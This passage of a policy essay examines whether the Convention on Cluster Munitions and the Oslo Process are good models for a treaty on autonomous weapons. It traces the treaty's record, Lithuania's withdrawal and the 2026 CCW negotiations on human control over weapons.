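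The cluster munitions treaty thus supports the form and justification of the bans and very little else. Docherty had ranked victim assistance as its greatest advance, but in the proposal those provisions serve only as evidence that weapons treaties recognize human dignity. They concern how governments treat people after an attack, so they are weak support for a rule on how to choose targets. The term "positive obligations" also changes meaning, from duties that mostly repair damage under the treaty to duties that, in the proposal, regulate how armed forces use a weapon. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that "no single source constitutes a model response."

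The Mine Ban Treaty is a closer precedent because it distinguishes weapons by human control. It prohibits mines that explode when a person steps on or comes near them, but not mines that a soldier watches and detonates by remote control. The cluster munitions treaty is a less suitable model on this point, because one of its criteria for exempting a weapon is that each submunition can detect and engage a target. The submunitions of the German SMArt-155 shell search for vehicles with their own sensors after firing. Those sensors help make the shell lawful under the 2008 convention, but would also bring it within the scope of the proposed treaty. The two treaties would still be compatible, because the campaign would regulate weapons that target vehicles, not necessarily ban them.

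### Did the campaign copy too much?

Rosert and Sauer, two German political scientists, had published their critique of the campaign in May 2020. They also wanted binding rules, and Sauer belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that had raised the issue before the campaign existed. They compared the campaign with those against landmines and blinding lasers, looking at how each described the problem, whom it mobilized and where it negotiated. They found that building coalitions and supplying expertise had worked again, but that the campaign had borrowed arguments and a choice of forum that did not suit autonomous weapons. They mention cluster munitions only in passing, but most of their objections also apply to Docherty's model.

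Campaigners against cluster munitions had casualty figures, clearance records and survivors who could address the delegates. When governments called the M85 reliable, researchers could check the claim in Lebanese fields. For autonomous weapons, Rosert and Sauer found no pictures of victims and no data showing a global crisis. They also did not expect these weapons to cause a characteristic injury, because many different weapons can operate autonomously. If a government promises that future autonomous weapons will be accurate, no field study can yet refute it. Rosert and Sauer add that the name "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the problem sound like science fiction, which helps opponents call a treaty premature.

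Docherty answers by citing the ban on blinding lasers. In October 1995 the CCW's members prohibited the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies had deployed them on any scale. Sweden and Switzerland had begun to pursue a ban in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross held four meetings of technical, medical, psychological and legal experts between 1989 and 1991. The United States opposed the ban at first but became a leading supporter. Human Rights Watch also cites the ban in response to the fear of stifling useful technology, since surgeons still use lasers and armed forces still aim them at equipment.

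The precedent of blinding lasers shows that governments can ban a weapon without waiting for victims, but it does not show much more. Everyone could imagine being blinded, and the weapon had a single, recognizable effect. The ban was also narrow. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of war, but the United States secured a text that covers only weapons designed to blind and leaves out accidental injuries. Armed forces kept lasers for finding ranges, guiding bombs and disabling sensors. Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers are a narrower class than fully autonomous weapons. Banning autonomous weapons would require armies to give up a capability they could use in many kinds of equipment.

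That breadth leads to the objection Rosert and Sauer consider most important. Inspectors can recognize, count and destroy cluster munitions, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, in varying degrees. An autonomous drone may look identical to a remotely piloted one, and a software update could make the piloted drone autonomous. The general duty of human control partly meets this objection because it applies to how people use force, whatever the machine. The proposed bans on development and production do not resolve it, because somebody must still decide which systems lack control "by their nature." Human Rights Watch points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention separates weapons from peaceful uses of the same chemicals, but that convention has an inspectorate, and chemicals leave physical traces.

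Military demand also differs. By 2008 many cluster munitions were decades old, and some governments had already stopped using theirs. Supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to need fewer personnel, work when an enemy jams communications, and react faster than any human operator. Docherty sees the competition for them as a reason to act, and said in a statement reported by Common Dreams (2022) that a new treaty "would help stem arms races" by stigmatizing the removal of human control. Her own 2013 article describes a less encouraging precedent, in which the major powers accepted the ban on chemical weapons after they had developed alternatives and begun to fear that other countries would acquire chemical weapons. A similar fear of cheap autonomous weapons in other hands might eventually persuade them, though this would be security disarmament in her terms. Military value can also change.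 Armies once considered antipersonnel mines indispensable, and campaigners helped overturn that view with studies showing that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars.

Victim assistance has no clear counterpart in the proposal. Article 36's *The value of ‘victim assistance’ in international agreements on civilian protection* recommends including it in future agreements on weapons that cause humanitarian harm, but acknowledges that different problems may need different kinds of help. Negotiators could add such an article to a treaty on autonomous weapons. But a person wounded by an autonomous drone needs the same surgery and income as one wounded by a piloted drone, and may never learn which kind it was. Autonomy also leaves behind nothing comparable to duds or radioactive soil. Such a victim would particularly lack somebody to hold responsible. Records of who activated the system,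 and with what limits, would help more with that than medical care would.

### Changes in the campaign's position

Rosert and Sauer recommended three changes. They advised campaigners to argue mainly from human dignity rather than from machines' inability to tell soldiers from civilians, which better sensors might one day fix. They wanted the treaty to require human control instead of banning a category of weapon. They also advised staying in the CCW and contesting its consensus rule, which they regarded as a tradition that the convention does not strictly require.

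The campaign had already moved toward the second recommendation in its November 2019 paper, as Rosert and Sauer acknowledged, so it was not responding to them. In 2013 the campaign had called for a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. In December 2021 Human Rights Watch (2021) asked for a treaty "to retain meaningful human control over the use of force." Dignity had also become more prominent, as the basis for the proposed ban on systems that target people. The campaign kept its legal objections, but the 2020 report added one that does not depend on the limits of technology: even if a machine could exercise human judgment, the law was written for people to apply.

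Disagreement remained over where to negotiate. Rosert and Sauer thought 30 supporting states were too few for a separate process, and no government had taken the role that Norway played for cluster munitions. In November 2022, Human Rights Watch nevertheless urged governments in *An Agenda for Action* to move negotiations out of the deadlocked CCW and into a forum where they could decide by vote.

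## The model under test, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, on the fifteenth anniversary of the Convention on Cluster Munitions' adoption in Dublin, Docherty made her own case for leaving the CCW. In an essay for Just Security (2023), an online journal of law and security policy, she argued that the Convention works and that governments could repeat the process that produced it for a treaty on autonomous weapons. These claims need separate tests, because a good treaty can come out of circumstances that will not recur.

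As evidence that the treaty works, Docherty wrote that its members had destroyed 99 percent of their stockpiles and had obeyed the ban on use. She also thought that stigma was restraining states outside it. The United States had used cluster munitions only once since 2003, in Yemen. Russia and Ukraine, which had not joined, were both using them, but NATO states had refused to supply them to Ukraine, though by July this was no longer true of all of them.

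### What the members have done

The members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in December 2023, when Peru disposed of the last ones, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2024). *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*, the campaigners' annual report, lists 1.49 million cluster munitions and 179 million submunitions destroyed by 42 states parties, as summarized by Mines Action Canada (2026). These figures rely on what governments declared, since the treaty provides for no inspections. The total is only about a fifth of the estimated American stockpile in 1994. Still, armies can no longer fire or sell the destroyed weapons, whatever happens to the treaty.

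The Monitor's researchers have confirmed no use, production or transfer of cluster munitions by any state after it joined the convention, but Mali, a state party, may soon become an exception. Somebody used cluster munitions in northern Mali in May 2026, and the researchers could not establish who. Mine Action Review, a project that tracks clearance, considers it possible that Africa Corps, a Russian force supporting Mali's army, supplied them. Mali broke the treaty if its army used them, and it is still responsible if Africa Corps personnel did, because a state answers for foreign forces it contracts.

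Members have been slower to clear land that is already contaminated. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the same report, says that 114 square kilometers of land were released in 2025, 15 percent more than the year before. But no member finished clearing its territory that year, and only Bosnia and Herzegovina had done so since 2021. Governments have made 22 requests for more time to clear their land, 14 of them in the past five years.

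Victim assistance, one of the treaty's central duties, has proved vulnerable to aid cuts by the United States, which never joined the treaty but had been paying for this work in Laos. The main long-term assistance project there closed after the cuts, and the qualifier in Article 6 left Laos with no claim on other members for replacement funding.

### Casualties and use outside the treaty

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025. MAG (2026), a demining charity, calculates that this was nearly 240 percent more than in 2024. It was the third-highest total since counting began in 2010, according to B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026), a Danish report of a Reuters story; the highest was 1,172, in 2022. Attacks caused 946 of the casualties, all in Ukraine and Myanmar, which are not members of the convention. Old duds caused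 the other 117, some of them in member states such as Laos and Iraq.

Ukraine accounted for 927 casualties, so the worldwide total depends mostly on one war. The count is certainly too low, because many cases go unreported. Civilians made up 87 percent of the casualties whose status the Monitor's researchers knew, but that share may be inflated because armies rarely publish how their own soldiers were hurt. Figures for children are less reliable. The researchers recorded at least 34 children among the casualties of 2025 and warned that data on age were very limited, while the Danish report gives the share of children as about two-fifths.

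The confirmed users of cluster munitions in the latest reporting period were Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all outside the treaty. Three Iranian attacks on Israel in 2026 killed at least eight people, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). The researchers could not verify allegations against Israel, Pakistan, the Houthi forces in Yemen or the United States.

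Docherty had predicted in 2009 that stigma would restrain states outside the convention, and the American record since her essay is mixed. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, invoked that stigma when he condemned Iran for using an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition," which is also the argument for the ban. But the stigma has not stopped his government from buying cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) cites a reported Pentagon contract, worth at least $210 million, to buy new ones from an Israeli state manufacturer. In December 2025 the United States also voted for the first time against the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the convention. Russia was the only other state to vote against it, while 138 states voted in favor, including 25 that are not parties to the treaty.

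### Transfers to Ukraine, and through member states

President Joe Biden approved the first transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023. American budget laws have restricted such exports since 2009, but a president can bypass the restriction by declaring the aid "vital" to national security. His administration made at least seven transfers by October 2024 and never disclosed the quantities, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026).

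Some of the munitions came from an American base in Germany and crossed German territory. Germany is a state party, so its role in the transfers brings the dispute over Article 21 into practice. The permissive reading would presumably allow the transit, while Docherty's strict reading would treat knowing help with a transfer as banned assistance. Human Rights Watch urged all states parties to oppose transit, but it said the German case raised "interpretive issues" and did not call it a violation.

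A larger case may follow. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it was prepared to let Türkiye send Ukraine almost 50,000 American-designed rockets, missiles and shells containing more than 10 million submunitions. Companies from Bulgaria, which is also a member of the convention, would take part. Members therefore have a clean record on their own use, production and transfers, but it remains unsettled whether some have helped non-members do things the convention bans members from doing.

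### The military case, and Lithuania's withdrawal

Supporters of the transfers repeat the old argument that an army without cluster munitions needs far more ordinary shells. This matters most to an army that is running short, and Biden gave Ukraine's shortage of ammunition as his reason in 2023. In its letter on the Turkish stocks, the State Department wrote that they would strengthen Ukraine's "fire support capabilities" against the Russian invasion and that Ukraine already had similar munitions. Ukraine also fires cluster munitions mostly on its own territory, so the government asking for them will have to clear the duds itself.

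Human Rights Watch replies that the Turkish munitions are more than 30 years old, inaccurate and unreliable. Even at a failure rate of 1 percent, the ceiling in the American export rule, 10 million submunitions would leave about 100,000 duds. A government's consent does not protect the farmers who find them. The draft *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026), which Laos circulated before the members met in Vientiane, goes further and states that "any perceived military utility is outweighed by the humanitarian harm." This is a judgment, because although campaigners count the civilians hurt, nobody has published figures on what the weapon achieved in Ukraine.

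Lithuania's government began to consider leaving the treaty after the American transfers started, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *A serious decision for international humanitarian law* (2024). Parliament approved withdrawal by 103 votes to one on 18 July 2024. In Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions*, Defense Minister Laurynas Kasčiūnas argued that such conventions matter "when all countries adhere to them" and that Russia did not. The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, making Lithuania the first state to leave a multilateral treaty banning an entire class of weapons.

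His objection applies to any ban that an adversary has not joined, and the treaty's supporters knew in 2008 that Russia would stay out. They answer that the ban does not depend on reciprocity because it also protects civilians from a member's own weapons. That answer is harder to accept for a state that borders Russia, as Lithuania does. At the members' meeting in September 2024, two-thirds of the participating states expressed concern about Lithuania's withdrawal, according to ICBL-CMC's *12 MSP to the Convention on Cluster Munitions*. No other state has withdrawn. Nigeria, South Sudan and Vanuatu have joined since 2023, and the convention has 112 states parties.

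Docherty acknowledged the pressure in October 2025, when she spoke at the UN for nearly 100 organizations. She described "attacks on multiple fronts," including new use of landmines and cluster munitions, but maintained that humanitarian disarmament can "weather geopolitical tempests" (Human Rights Watch, *Joint Civil Society Statement on Humanitarian Disarmament*, 2025). At the review conference in Vientiane, from 14 to 18 September 2026, members agreed on a new five-year action plan, as CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) reports. The agreement supports her view at least by showing that members are willing to carry on. The conference's draft declaration expressed deep regret at Lithuania's departure and concern that it could become a precedent for leaving other treaties.

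### Four lessons from the Oslo Process

Docherty's second claim concerns how the treaty came about. She identifies four features of the Oslo Process that the CCW lacks.

The Oslo Process was open to every government, but each had to accept the goal of a ban before taking full part. In the CCW, even members that oppose a treaty can help write its negotiating mandate. The Oslo governments set themselves a deadline of less than two years. The CCW's members had been discussing autonomous weapons for almost ten years when Docherty wrote. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later called for negotiations to start by 2026, but his call was not binding on them.

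Because states could vote, no single state could veto the outcome. Docherty contrasts this with the CCW's meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in May 2023, where diplomats bargained past midnight over a draft that reflected the two-tier approach of bans and regulations. They were left with the conclusion that states must not use these weapons if the weapons cannot be used lawfully, which she calls "true but rather obvious."

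Her fourth feature is the inclusion of campaigners, international organizations and survivors. At the same May meeting, Russia insisted that observers leave the informal sessions, over the objections of 21 countries. Under the consensus rule, a state can also use its veto to limit outside scrutiny.

Docherty suggests the UN General Assembly as another possible forum, since it produced the nuclear ban treaty with much the same features. It can set a deadline and decide by vote. But governments can join negotiations there without first endorsing their goal, so opponents could argue for exceptions, though they could not block the result. Supporters avoided that problem in 2017 because the nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks, but military powers might not boycott future negotiations.

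### Back to the CCW

Docherty wrote in 2023 that the CCW process "seems after 10 years to have run its course." It then made more progress than she had expected. The members instructed their expert group to formulate elements of an instrument. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that 42 states declared the group's draft ready for negotiation in September 2025. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, noted that some of the 42 had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons.

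One passage of the draft would let states develop and acquire prohibited systems for training and for work on countermeasures. The chair told delegates that he had taken it from the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Some delegates saw it as a loophole. The exception has done little harm in the 2008 treaty, where it covers a limited number of munitions. Only six members still keep any live ones, and Germany, which has the most, has 50. A limit on numbers would restrict software much less, because an army can develop it for one drone and then copy it onto a thousand.

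On 1 September 2026 Docherty told the experts that the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations was "a valuable framework" (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Days later Human Rights Watch called the experts' final text a sufficient basis for negotiations and asked the CCW's review conference to start them in November (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Campaigners were again asking the CCW for the mandate that Docherty had advised governments to seek elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots' August briefing (2026) also identified a procedural way forward if consensus failed.

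The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it open negotiations on rules to keep machines from killing without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand had also proposed the cluster munitions mandate that failed at the CCW's review conference in November 2006.

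Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning on the last day. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be legally binding.

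The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse." The nearest precedent, the CCW's 2007 undertaking on cluster munitions, was similarly noncommittal and produced no agreement.

### Whether to leave

Docherty's argument for another forum is stronger now than when Rosert and Sauer judged 30 supporting states too few for a separate process. Around 100 states now want binding rules, more than twice the 46 that endorsed the Oslo Declaration. Delay is also a bigger problem than it was with cluster munitions, which were already an old weapon by 2007. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, told Reuters in an interview that ThePrint published: "We will be overtaken by technological developments."

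One objection is that an autonomous weapons treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would bind few of the states that build these weapons. The cluster munitions treaty supports this objection to some extent, since every confirmed user and producer is outside it. That treaty could still require its members to destroy 179 million submunitions, whereas many supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty probably have nothing comparable to give up.

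Staying in the CCW would not necessarily bind the military powers either. A CCW protocol applies only to states that accept it, so the United States or Russia could weaken the text and then decline to join. The CCW does offer a chance that they will agree to something and keep to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross cites the CCW's ban on blinding lasers as proof that this can happen before a weapon spreads, but by then the United States had come to support that ban. States also have options short of a treaty. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* criticizes the debate for treating a treaty as the only question, and notes that states agreed on guiding principles in 2019.

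Much depends on governments in the middle, such as France and Germany. If they joined a separate treaty, it would cover countries with advanced arms industries. But declaring a CCW draft ready for negotiation does not commit them to negotiate without the United States. At the Dublin negotiations, both belonged to the like-minded group that obtained the clause on joint operations. They might ask for a similar clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the transit of American munitions through Germany suggests how it could work in practice.

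A separate process would also need a government to start it, as Norway did in 2006. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2025) concluded before the Geneva conference that progress would require more political will and leadership. After the Geneva talks, Farge found observers and former military officers who thought states should consider a new process, but reported no government offering to host one.
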